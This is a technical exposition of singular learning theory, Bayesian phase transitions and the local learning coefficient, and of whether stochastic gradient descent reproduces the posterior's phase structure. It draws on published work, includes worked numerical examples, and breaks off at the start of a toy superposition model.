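# Stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian learning: when training reproduces the phase transitions of the posterior

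## How the posterior changes with data and how SGD changes with training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training a network means choosing parameters so that the function fits a set of examples. Engineers nearly always do this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each computed from a few of the examples. Bayesian learning instead starts with a probability distribution over all possible parameters and reweights it according to how well each setting accounts for the examples. The result is a distribution over networks, called the posterior, rather than the single network that SGD produces.

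Both the posterior and the network that SGD is training can change abruptly. During training, the error often stays level for a long time and then falls steeply. The posterior can change in a similar way as the dataset grows. Up to a certain number of examples, nearly all of its weight lies on one kind of network, and somewhat beyond that number, nearly all of it lies on another. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, has theorems about these jumps in the posterior. Nothing as general exists for the jumps in SGD, so one might try to apply Watanabe's theorems to them. Whether that works depends a good deal on exactly what one compares.

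### The posterior and the SGD update

Write w for the list of d parameters and p(x|w) for the probability that the network with parameters w assigns to an observation x. This family of distributions is the model. Given n observations, the training loss is the average negative log-probability:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i|w)

Squared error has this form, up to constants, if p is a Gaussian centred on the network's output. Averaging over the true distribution of the data, and not over the sample, gives the population loss L(w), which L_n approaches as n grows. A prior φ(w) encodes how plausible each w is before any data arrive. The posterior is then

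p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·L_n(w))

Because of the factor n in the exponent, smaller differences in loss matter as data accumulate, and the prior matters less. If two networks' losses differ by 0.01, 100 examples multiply the posterior odds in favor of the better one by e, about 2.7, while 1,000 examples multiply them by about 22,000.

A tempered posterior multiplies the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β > 0, so its density is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nβ·L_n(w)). It approaches the prior as β goes to 0, equals the ordinary posterior at β = 1, and puts almost all its weight on the best-fitting parameters when β is very large. Because n and β appear in the exponent only as the product nβ, a tempered posterior with 2,000 examples and β = 1/2 looks roughly like an ordinary posterior with 1,000 examples.

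SGD works differently. At step t it draws a batch of b examples and moves the parameters against the average gradient of their losses:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ_{i in batch} ∇(−log p(x_i|w_t))

Here η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. For example, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network for 4,500 passes through 1,000 examples, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. The dataset stayed the same for all 225,000 steps.

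### The local learning coefficient

Classical large-sample statistics assumes that different parameters give different predictions and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameter. Statisticians call models that meet both assumptions regular and all others singular. Neural networks are singular. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all the weights and the bias going into the unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. The best parameters therefore form a curve or a surface, possibly with crossings and corners, along which the loss has no curvature.

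The way to measure this degeneracy is to count nearly optimal parameters. Take a local minimum w\* of L, draw a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m ≥ 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named λ the local learning coefficient (LLC) and m the local multiplicity.

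Two losses with a single parameter illustrate this. If L(w) = w², the condition L < ε means |w| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If L(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter minimum, which has the smaller λ, has an interval ten times as long. Steepness alone does not change λ. With L(w) = 100w², the interval is a tenth as long as for w², but it still shrinks as ε^(1/2), and only c has changed. The LLC therefore differs from older measures of flatness, which are based on curvature.

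If the loss has d parameters and curves upward in every direction around its minimum, λ = d/2. Each direction in which the loss curves upward contributes 1/2, and a direction along which it is constant contributes nothing. That is why Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when one halves an already small tolerance. Under both interpretations, a smaller λ means a simpler solution, in a sense that has little to do with the raw parameter count.

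The multiplicity m matters less than λ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the loss a²b², which is zero on both axes, on a square. The region where the loss is below ε has an area of order ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the two axes cross.

Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a two-layer ReLU network with 21 parameters and got values between 0.53 and 0.56, far below the d/2 = 10.5 of a regular model. They expected λ to rise as they made the target function more complicated. The estimates did rise, from 0.526 to 0.540 to 0.555, but with standard deviations of up to 0.027, I would not rely on that trend. The gap from 10.5 is far larger than those standard deviations.

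### Free energy and the critical sample size

The free energy of a model is minus the log of the total weight of its posterior before normalisation:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n·L_n(w)) dw

Watanabe proved that for large n

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded random term

where w₀ is an optimal parameter. The term n·L_n(w₀) is the price of misfit, and it grows in proportion to the data. The term λ·log n is the price of complexity, and a rough argument shows where it comes from. Once a parameter's loss exceeds the minimum by more than about 1/n, the factor exp(−n·L_n) suppresses it, so the integral mostly collects parameters within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law these fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the log of that is λ·log n. The multiplicity term hardly moves (at a million examples log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6), and the remainder absorbs constants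 such as the density of the prior near w₀. In a regular model λ = d/2, and the first two terms are the familiar Bayesian information criterion. Using that criterion on a neural network, as Murfet and colleagues point out, charges the network for parameters that do nothing.

If the model can represent the truth exactly, the same coefficient also determines the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on new data, which is λ/n to leading order.

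Now split the parameter space into regions, each containing one kind of solution, and apply the formula to each region separately. These regions are the phases. Chen and colleagues lump everything of order log log n and below into a constant, which gives phase α the free energy

F_α(n) ≈ n·L_α + λ_α·log n + c_α

and the phase's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F_α). The phase with the lowest free energy holds the most weight.

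For two phases A and B, let ΔL = L_B − L_A, and likewise Δλ and Δc. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives F_B − F_A = n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc. The phases trade places where this difference is zero:

n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size, and the change of order there is a Bayesian phase transition.

An invented case: phase A has loss 0.50 and λ = 2, phase B has loss 0.48 and λ = 5, and the constants are equal. Then ΔL = −0.02 and Δλ = 3, and the condition becomes n/log n = 3/0.02 = 150. Trying values of n gives a solution at about 1,042. (There is another root just above n = 1, where a large-sample formula means nothing.)

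| n | F_A | F_B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 262.4 | 271.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 514.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1,042 | 534.9 | 534.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,100 | 564.0 | 563.0 | 27% | 73% |
| 1,500 | 764.6 | 756.6 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Phase B fits better at every n. With 500 examples, its better fit lowers its relative free energy by 0.02 × 500 = 10, while its extra complexity raises it by 3 × log 500, about 18.6. The first term grows like n and the second only like log n, so B eventually has the lower free energy. The constant terms affect when this happens. With Δc = 2, for example because the prior puts less density near B, the crossing moves from n = 1,042 to about 1,158.

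A Bayesian transition from phase A to a phase B with lower loss normally needs a rise in λ. If the constants are equal and B has both lower loss and a λ no larger than A's, B has the lower free energy from the start, so no transition occurs. With Δc = 0, the condition for a transition is n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL, and when ΔL is negative the right-hand side is positive only if Δλ is positive. Unequal constants allow exceptions, because a prior that gives B little enough weight can delay the transition to B even when B's λ is the same or smaller. Such transitions tend to occur at small n, where the formula is least reliable. If two phases have exactly the same loss, the phase with the smaller λ gains weight as n grows, so λ falls instead of rising.

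With three phases, the posterior can skip one. If we add a phase C with loss 0.46 and λ = 7 to the example, C overtakes B at about n = 647, before B overtakes A, and then overtakes A at about n = 842. B never holds the most weight, although it lies between A and C in both loss and complexity. For B to lead at some sample size, the step from B to C would have to reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the step from A to B. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish a local transition, in which two phases merely swap places in the ranking, from a global one, in which the leading phase changes. When someone claims that a training run matches the posterior, it matters which of these they checked.

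All of this assumes that a large-sample formula holds at a particular finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone may not settle whether it does in a given case, and that one has to sample the posterior to find out. The theory also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters, which ReLU networks can violate. This may not matter much in practice, since Murfet and colleagues got nearly the same estimates of λ when they replaced ReLU with an analytic approximation.

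### Estimating the coefficient around a trained network

Exact values of λ are scarce. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds λ for any polynomial in two variables, which gives an idea of the distance to a network with millions. For real networks researchers use the estimator of Lau and colleagues. They start at the trained parameters w\* and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds Gaussian noise to each, so as to sample from the tempered posterior with β = 1/log n. A penalty (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² keeps the walk near w\*. They average the loss along the walk and compute

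λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n along the walk − L_n(w\*))

They perturb the network's weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. The one-parameter examples confirm that this is the right quantity. Without the penalty, a density proportional to exp(−nβ·w²) gives w² an average of 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them), one of the few families of networks for which λ is known. The estimates tracked the known values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) later introduced a stricter test, with exact values of λ for individual solutions, and the results were more mixed. Plain SGLD could be accurate on average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged.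 It also consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions. A variant that rescales the step for each parameter was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions by λ more reliably. Most applications need correct rankings because their claims are about whether λ rises or falls.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD converges on landscapes like these. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the estimator probably keeps a bias that depends on the step size, however long it runs. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) defines the coefficient on a ball whose radius the user must choose, and in practice γ takes the place of that radius. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sensibly advises letting the walk go far enough to capture the minimum but not so far that it includes neighbouring ones, which leaves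 room for judgement.

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but many plateaus in training lie near saddle points. The loss still falls in some directions there, so the volume of parameters with loss below L(w\*) + ε does not shrink to zero as ε does. The estimator still gives a number at a saddle, but Levine lists what the right quantity would be there as an open problem. So when a plot shows λ̂ climbing during training, the values on the early plateaus may not estimate anything the theory defines.

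### Two clocks and three senses of "reproduce"

Bayesian phase transitions happen as the sample size n grows. Transitions in training, or dynamical transitions, happen as the training time t grows. In a dynamical transition, the run lingers near one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and later near another. In the run of 225,000 steps above, n stayed at 1,000, so the posterior for that dataset stayed fixed while the network changed. One can also compute how the posterior changes from n = 500 to n = 1,500 without training anything. The critical sample size depends on losses, coefficients and the prior, but not on the learning rate, batch size or starting point, all of which can affect where an SGD run goes.

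The number of examples and the number of training steps are easiest to confuse when every batch consists of new examples, because SGD has then seen b·t examples after t steps. Even then, the posterior after n examples depends on the product of all n likelihoods and weights every region of parameter space at once, while an SGD step uses only the current batch and starts from where the previous step ended. Chen and colleagues state that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition, because posterior weight can shift between two phases that are too far apart, or separated by too high a loss barrier, for SGD to move from one to the other.

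People who say that SGD reproduces the behaviour of the posterior can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that SGD and the posterior share the same phases, meaning that the solutions training runs stay near for a long time are also the solutions around which the posterior concentrates at some sample size. This is partly to be expected, because both depend on the same loss surface. SGD slows down where the gradient vanishes, and the posterior concentrates around low-loss points.

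A stronger claim is that the transitions come in the same order. If training goes from A to B and then to C, the posterior should go from A to B at some sample size and from B to C at a larger one. This claim can fail even when all the phases match. In the three-phase example, a run that visited A, B and C in turn would pass through B, which the posterior skips, at least in its global transitions. Agreement in order also does not predict how many steps a run spends on each plateau.

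The most demanding claim is that the distributions agree, so that the parameters SGD produces, over many runs or one very long run, are distributed according to the posterior or some tempered version of it. This claim gives numerical predictions. In the two-phase example with n = 1,000, about two thirds of the runs should end in A and one third in B, although B has the lower loss. It neither implies the claim about order nor follows from it, because a process could reach the right distribution at a fixed n after visiting the phases in any order, or visit them in the right order and end with the wrong proportions. Using evidence for one claim to support the others therefore requires a separate argument.

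Watanabe's theorems alone support none of the three, because they are about Bayesian learning. Levine calls the theory exact for that case and "not directly" applicable to SGD. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) argues that true Bayesian inference is computationally out of reach, and that there is little reason in advance to expect the methods people use in its place to favour the most singular solutions. Murfet and colleagues listed "SGD vs the posterior" first among their open problems in 2020, and Levine still considers it open. As a possible lead, Murfet and colleagues cited a group of papers suggesting that SGD with small batches approximately follows a random process whose long-run distribution is the posterior.

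## The view that SGD samples from the posterior

That suggestion is based on Langevin dynamics, a random process physicists use to describe a particle moving downhill while molecules knock it about. If random batches act on a network as the molecules act on the particle, a long SGD run spends time in each region of parameter space in proportion to the region's probability under the posterior, or under a tempered posterior. The strongest version of the view is that training works this way, with the learning rate and batch size setting the temperature, and that runs end up in each phase in proportion to its posterior probability.

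### Why equal noise in every direction leads to the posterior

Langevin dynamics changes the parameters according to

dw = −∇L_n(w)·dt + √(2T)·dW

In a short time dt, the parameters move down the gradient and also take a random Gaussian step with variance 2T·dt in every direction, where T is a constant called the temperature.

To see where this leads, imagine a huge number of networks that follow the equation with independent kicks, and let ρ(w, t) be their density at w. The gradient carries them downhill, which is a flow of −ρ∇L_n. The kicks spread them from crowded regions into emptier ones, which is a flow of −T∇ρ. The density at a point rises when more networks flow in than out, so

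∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L_n + T∇ρ)

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. Suppose ρ is proportional to exp(−L_n/T). Then ∇ρ = −ρ∇L_n/T, so T∇ρ = −ρ∇L_n and the two terms in the bracket cancel at every w. There is no net flow anywhere, so ρ is a steady state.

Other densities move towards it. As ρ evolves under the Fokker–Planck equation, the average loss under ρ minus T times the entropy of ρ falls at a rate equal to the integral of the squared flow divided by ρ, so it stops falling only when the flow is zero everywhere.

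With T = 1/n, the steady state is exp(−n·L_n), the posterior for a flat prior. With T = 1/(nβ), it is the tempered posterior. Adding −T·log φ(w) to the loss includes a prior φ, because it multiplies the steady state by φ(w). The starting point and the heights of the barriers don't affect the steady state, only how long the networks take to reach it.

### SGLD and the dictionary between training and inference

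Welling and Teh introduced SGLD, the sampler behind the LLC estimates, in 2011 to make posterior sampling practical for large datasets. Its gradient steps are proportional to ε, the noise it adds has variance ε, and the noise from the random batches has variance proportional to ε². Cutting ε by a factor of ten cuts the variance of the added noise tenfold and that of the batch noise a hundredfold. When ε is tiny, only the added noise matters, and it is equally strong in every direction, but the sampler also moves more slowly. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), Mandt, Hoffman and Blei calculated that if ε is instead kept constant, the samples near a minimum spread out more widely than the posterior. Ordinary SGD adds no noise, so all its randomness comes from the batches, and this is the noise that becomes negligible in SGLD as ε shrinks.

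If Langevin noise is accepted as a substitute for batch noise, the settings of a training run correspond to parts of a posterior. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, adds γ‖w‖²/2 to the loss. Dividing this term by the temperature T gives a Gaussian prior with variance T/γ. Raising the temperature at fixed weight decay therefore both reduces the influence of the data and widens the prior. Without weight decay the prior is flat, and there may be no steady state. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU unit. Its valley of solutions extends to infinity and narrows only as 1/a, so exp(−L/T) has an infinite integral and cannot be normalised.

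Squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise on the labels, and how much noise depends on whether one averages or sums the errors. Two recent theories of feature learning (how hidden units adapt to a task) differ on this. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) averages the errors over the P training examples, while *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses half their sum.

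| | Göring and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Mean squared error | Half the summed squared error |
| Prior variance | T/γ | T/γ |
| Variance of the label noise | TP/2 | T |
| Effect of more data at fixed T | Label noise grows, total weight of the data term stays the same | Label noise stays the same, total weight of the data term grows |

Both are mean-field theories, which replace the influence of all the other neurons on a given neuron with an average, and both contain phase transitions. Göring and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden units on sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on whether the number of negative values among a few chosen inputs is even or odd. The part of the output that matches the target function stayed at zero up to a critical number of examples and then rose abruptly, as their theory predicts. After the jump,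 however, the trained networks improved much faster than the theory predicted. Once they let the prior variance adapt separately for each input, the theory closely matched the networks' errors.

This jump occurs as the number of examples changes, but it differs from the transitions in Watanabe's theory. At fixed T, the data term in Göring and colleagues' model has the same total weight for 100 examples as for 1,000, so more data only make the training average more reliable. In the ordinary posterior, the factor n multiplies every difference in loss. Lowering the noise in their model also triggers the transition, and is closer to adding data in the ordinary posterior.

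Bauer and colleagues used the same approach to compare recurrent networks, which reuse one set of weights at every time step, with ordinary deep networks. When the target signal is weak compared with the randomness of the weights, the two behave alike. Above a critical signal strength, the recurrent network's internal states at different time steps align, but the deep network's layers do not.

In both papers, the networks that the theory closely matches were trained with Langevin noise. The comparisons confirm that SGLD on these networks behaves like Bayesian inference, but they do not test SGD. Bauer and colleagues call Langevin noise a "naive approximation" of the fluctuations from batches.

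### SGD near a quadratic minimum

Mandt and colleagues analysed SGD's own noise. They consider a run with a constant learning rate η and uniformly drawn batches of size b, and they assume the following:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C(w)/b, where C(w) is the covariance of the gradients of single examples.
2. C(w) is the same matrix C throughout the region that the run visits.
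3. The steps are small enough for an equation in continuous time to describe them.
4. In its steady state, the run stays where the loss is approximately wᵀAw/2, with the minimum at 0 and a matrix A whose eigenvalues are all positive.
5. C has full rank, so there is noise in every direction.

Under these assumptions SGD becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards the centre that grows in proportion to the distance. Its steady state is a Gaussian around the minimum. The covariance Σ of that Gaussian follows from a single step. The gradient part of the step multiplies w by I − ηA, and the noise adds a covariance of (η²/b)·C, so Σ becomes (I − ηA)Σ(I − ηA) + (η²/b)·C. In the steady state this must equal Σ again. For small η one can drop the term η²AΣA, which leaves

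AΣ + ΣA = (η/b)·C

The posterior near the same minimum is also Gaussian, with covariance A⁻¹/n. (Mandt and colleagues include the prior in the loss.) Substituting A⁻¹/n for Σ makes the left-hand side (2/n)·I, so SGD matches the posterior exactly only if C is a multiple of the identity matrix and η/b has the right value.

For any other C, one can still look for the learning rate that comes closest. Mandt and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Between these two Gaussians, it equals half of n·Tr(AΣ) − log|Σ|, plus a constant. Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = η·Tr(C)/(2b). Since Σ is proportional to η/b, log|Σ| is d·log(η/b) plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to η/b to zero then gives the best learning rate:

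η\* = 2·(b/n)·d/Tr(C)

The learning rate η has to be smaller when there are more data. Momentum only changes the scale of Σ, so it can compensate for a different learning rate or batch size.

Even with the best learning rate, the distribution of SGD iterates may match the posterior poorly. Suppose two parameters have equal curvature 1 but gradient variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The formula gives η/b = 2/n, and the variances of the SGD run are then 1.9/n and 0.1/n, whereas the posterior variance is 1/n for both. The run therefore spreads too widely in one direction and too narrowly in the other. Mandt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by (2b/n)·C⁻¹ instead of η yields exact posterior samples. This requires a d × d matrix, which is impractical for large networks. A diagonal version is feasible but only approximate.

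They compared the predicted and observed covariances for linear regression on wine quality data, and the two matched closely. But the loss of a linear regression is exactly quadratic, so their fourth assumption holds by construction. At least two of the five assumptions fail in a neural network. The covariance C is an average over n examples with the mean gradient subtracted, so its rank is at most n − 1. A network with more parameters than examples therefore cannot have noise in every direction unless someone adds it. The assumption that A has only positive eigenvalues is a bigger problem. Murfet and colleagues show that for ReLU networks the curvature matrix of the population loss is degenerate at every parameter that represents the truth exactly. Along a degenerate direction, the left-hand side of the covariance equation is zero, while the right-hand side is the noise in that direction.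 If there is noise, the run drifts without settling, and if there is none, the equation does not determine the spread.

This is a serious gap for explaining phase transitions. Where the fourth assumption holds, λ is d/2 in every phase, so all phases are equally complex and the trade-off between loss and λ that produces Bayesian transitions disappears. Mandt and colleagues also limit their claims to runs that are already close to an optimum. They write that their assumptions often fail in the earlier search phase, and that one can say little about it in general.

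### Learning rate, batch size and the choice between minima

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the argument from one minimum to the choice between several. They describe SGD by a Langevin-like equation whose noise has covariance g·F(w), where F(w) is again the covariance of single-example gradients and

g = η·(n/b − 1) ≈ η·n/b

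They call g the noise scale. If F were a constant c times the identity, SGD would be Langevin dynamics on the summed loss n·L_n at temperature g·c/2, which is 1/β in the notation of tempered posteriors. Doubling the amount of data with the same η and b would then double the temperature, and doubling the batch size as well would restore it.

They point out that in Langevin dynamics, the probability of ending up in a given minimum is proportional to the integral of the posterior over the bowl around it. This integral is the share exp(−F_α) of a phase. Noise can therefore lead a run away from the deepest minimum towards a wider one with more total weight. Test accuracy should then be highest at an intermediate level of noise.

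They found such a peak in a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. Momentum m should strengthen the noise by a factor of 1/(1 − m), and the best batch size grew in proportion to that factor too.

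These results are good evidence that the ratio η·n/b controls the amount of noise. They are weaker evidence that SGD samples a posterior, because the derivation of g holds for any covariance F(w), while sampling a posterior requires a very special one. Smith and Le acknowledge that batch noise is not isotropic and depends on the parameters, but they rely on earlier experiments in which this noise still drove SGD away from sharp minima.

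They also estimate the integral over each bowl with the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss as quadratic and penalises each direction by the logarithm of its curvature. For a degenerate direction, that logarithm is minus infinity. Murfet and colleagues tried the approximation on small singular networks, and its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the alternatives. The argument about bowls does not depend on the approximation, because Watanabe's formula, which uses λ in place of the curvatures, gives the integral for degenerate minima too.

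### Uneven noise gives a different steady state

If the noise is uneven, the cancellation in the Fokker–Planck equation breaks down. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, write the equation for SGD as

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L_n + T·∇·(Dρ))

where T = η/(2b) and D(w) is the covariance of single-example gradients. They assume that a unique steady state exists and write it as exp(−Φ/T). Their central result is that the function Φ coincides with the loss only if D is a constant multiple of the identity. Otherwise SGD settles into a distribution that belongs to some other loss.

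In the simplest case, there is one parameter, confined to an interval where the loss is constant. With a flat prior, the posterior is uniform on that interval, but SGD's steady-state density is inversely proportional to the noise variance. If the noise variance is twice as large on the left half as on the right, a long run spends one third of its time on the left and two thirds on the right.

With two or more parameters, SGD can also circulate, so that individual runs keep moving round in a preferred direction while the density stays constant, like water in a stirred cup. Near a quadratic minimum, this happens whenever the matrices A and C do not commute, meaning that the noise and the curvature have no common set of axes. Chaudhari and Soatto argue that circulation is typical of deep networks. They further assume that the circulating part of the motion neither gathers nor disperses probability,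 and conclude under this assumption that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops.

They measured D in a convolutional and a fully connected network on MNIST and in a convolutional network on the CIFAR datasets of small colour photographs. Its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters, so the noise was very far from isotropic. The eigenvalues looked nearly the same after 20%, 40% and 100% of training. This gives some support to Mandt and colleagues' assumption of constant noise, although the eigenvectors could still have changed.

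The evidence for loops is less direct. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data), discarded the first 1,000, and examined the frequencies in the weights' movement. Random motion around a minimum would give a flat spectrum and correlations that die out quickly. But they found low-frequency components, long correlations and gradients that remained large. A slow drift along nearly flat directions could also produce the low frequencies and long correlations, so the experiment is stronger evidence against random motion around a minimum than for loops.

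If Chaudhari and Soatto are right about Φ, SGD could reach a steady state and still not reproduce the posterior's phase transitions. Phases and free energies can be defined for exp(−Φ/T) just as for the posterior, but the dominant phase may change at a different sample size or not at all.

### How often SGD and Bayesian sampling find the same functions

The theoretical objections would matter less if SGD matched the posterior in practice. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether it does by comparing functions instead of parameters. They define a function as the list of labels a network gives to a fixed test set. With 100 test images and two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

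For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from new random parameters. They usually stopped each run at the first epoch in which the network classified every training example correctly, then counted how often each function appeared. For the Bayesian comparison they used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that randomly initialized networks approach as they get wider. They could sample its posterior directly with squared error, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, required a further approximation that made the estimates less accurate.

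The datasets were MNIST (odd versus even digits), Fashion-MNIST (two groups of clothing), IMDb film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements. The networks included fully connected, convolutional and recurrent ones, and the training methods included several variants of SGD.

The most detailed comparison used 10,000 MNIST images, squared error and a million samples each from SGD and the Gaussian process posterior. The two methods shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. This agreement is impressive given that there were 10³⁰ candidate functions. It became closer as Mingard and colleagues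 increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

Agreement was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the average errors were 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. They attribute this to a weaker preference for simple functions in the posterior. A rough correspondence between the two methods is enough for them to agree when the probabilities of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, but the details of training begin to matter as those differences shrink.

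Batch size was one such detail. With cross-entropy and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step for each parameter, the test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%, as the noise scale would suggest. With squared error, larger batches did better instead. The neural tangent kernel, an idealisation of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that SGD found in about a third of its runs.

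This evidence is limited in two ways when applied to phase transitions. First, a factor of ten is negligible next to 10³⁰, but near a critical sample size it is the difference between an even split and odds of ten to one. Second, the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, and Göring and colleagues show that the weights of such a network keep their prior distribution and that it responds smoothly to more data. The posterior that SGD matched so well therefore lacks the abrupt feature-learning transition that appears at finite width.

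Mingard and colleagues do not think that the match requires equilibrium either. They stopped most runs as soon as the training error reached zero, and they warn that the analogy with Langevin dynamics may hold only over "prohibitively long time-scales". They prefer the explanation that a function with a large volume of parameters also tends to have a large basin of attraction, so a run is more likely to reach it first. They compare this to evolution, where random mutation most often produces the RNA structures that the most sequences fold into. Such a process can give roughly the posterior's proportions at the end of training without ever moving back and forth between phases.

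### Sampling the posterior of a full-sized network

A Gaussian process is a substitute for the posterior of a finite network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) aimed to sample the posterior itself with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method gives the parameters a random momentum, simulates their motion over the loss surface for a long time, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that keeps the distribution correct. It uses the full dataset for every gradient, so there is no batch noise. They ran it on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network on IMDb reviews. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data.

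To check convergence, they compared the variation within each chain of samples to the variation across chains with different starting points. About 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for IMDb met the usual criterion, a ratio below 1.1. Most of the weights also met it, but some had such large ratios that the chains were clearly sampling different distributions. Part of this difference is harmless, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

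These results are mixed evidence for the view that SGD equilibrates. With the same total computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one, which suggests that barriers do not confine a chain to one small family of functions. But a purpose-built sampler with vast computing resources still failed to equilibrate in weight space, and ordinary training is far shorter. Comparing chains also cannot reveal a phase that none of them found.

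Izmailov and colleagues then compared these results with those of methods that need less computation. If separate SGD runs were draws from the posterior, averaging their predictions, as a deep ensemble does, would approximate the Bayesian prediction. They report that deep ensembles can generalise well, but that their predictions differ from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which performed better. The ensembles matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about as closely as standard SGLD did, even though SGLD is designed to sample the posterior. Neither method reproduces the posterior. SGLD is biased in practice because it uses finite step sizes and batches and has no rule for rejecting bad moves.

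### What equilibrium would imply for phase transitions

If SGD reached the steady state exp(−n·L_n) for every sample size n, comparing runs on datasets of different sizes would reveal every Bayesian phase transition.

An experimenter would have to adjust the training settings to see this. With isotropic noise of variance c per example, the temperature on the average loss is T = η·c/(2b), which does not depend on n. If η and b stay fixed, more data make L_n a better estimate of the population loss but do not increase the weight on loss differences. In the earlier two-phase example, the more complex phase B might then never take over, however large the dataset. To match the ordinary posterior, η/b must shrink as 1/n. Lowering the learning rate on a fixed dataset has much the same effect on the equilibrium as adding data, because 1/T takes the place of n in the free energy.

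The equilibrium does not change while n, η and b stay constant. The plateaus and sudden drops of an ordinary training run must therefore occur as it approaches equilibrium, a process the steady state does not describe. To reproduce the posterior's transitions, a run would also have to reach equilibrium between phases, not only within one, but Mandt and colleagues note that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

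## The view that SGD and the posterior pass through the same phases in the same order

A training run that never reaches equilibrium could still move through the same phases as the posterior in the same order, as if more training had the same effect as more data. Chen and colleagues tested this on a network with only 18 parameters, small enough for them to write down the loss exactly and compile a list of phases. Daniel Murfet, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in *31*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that even in toy systems it had not been clear whether the posterior makes the predicted jumps.

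### Six features in two dimensions

The network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to recover all six. It is a version of the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Superposition means that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions to store them in. The output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

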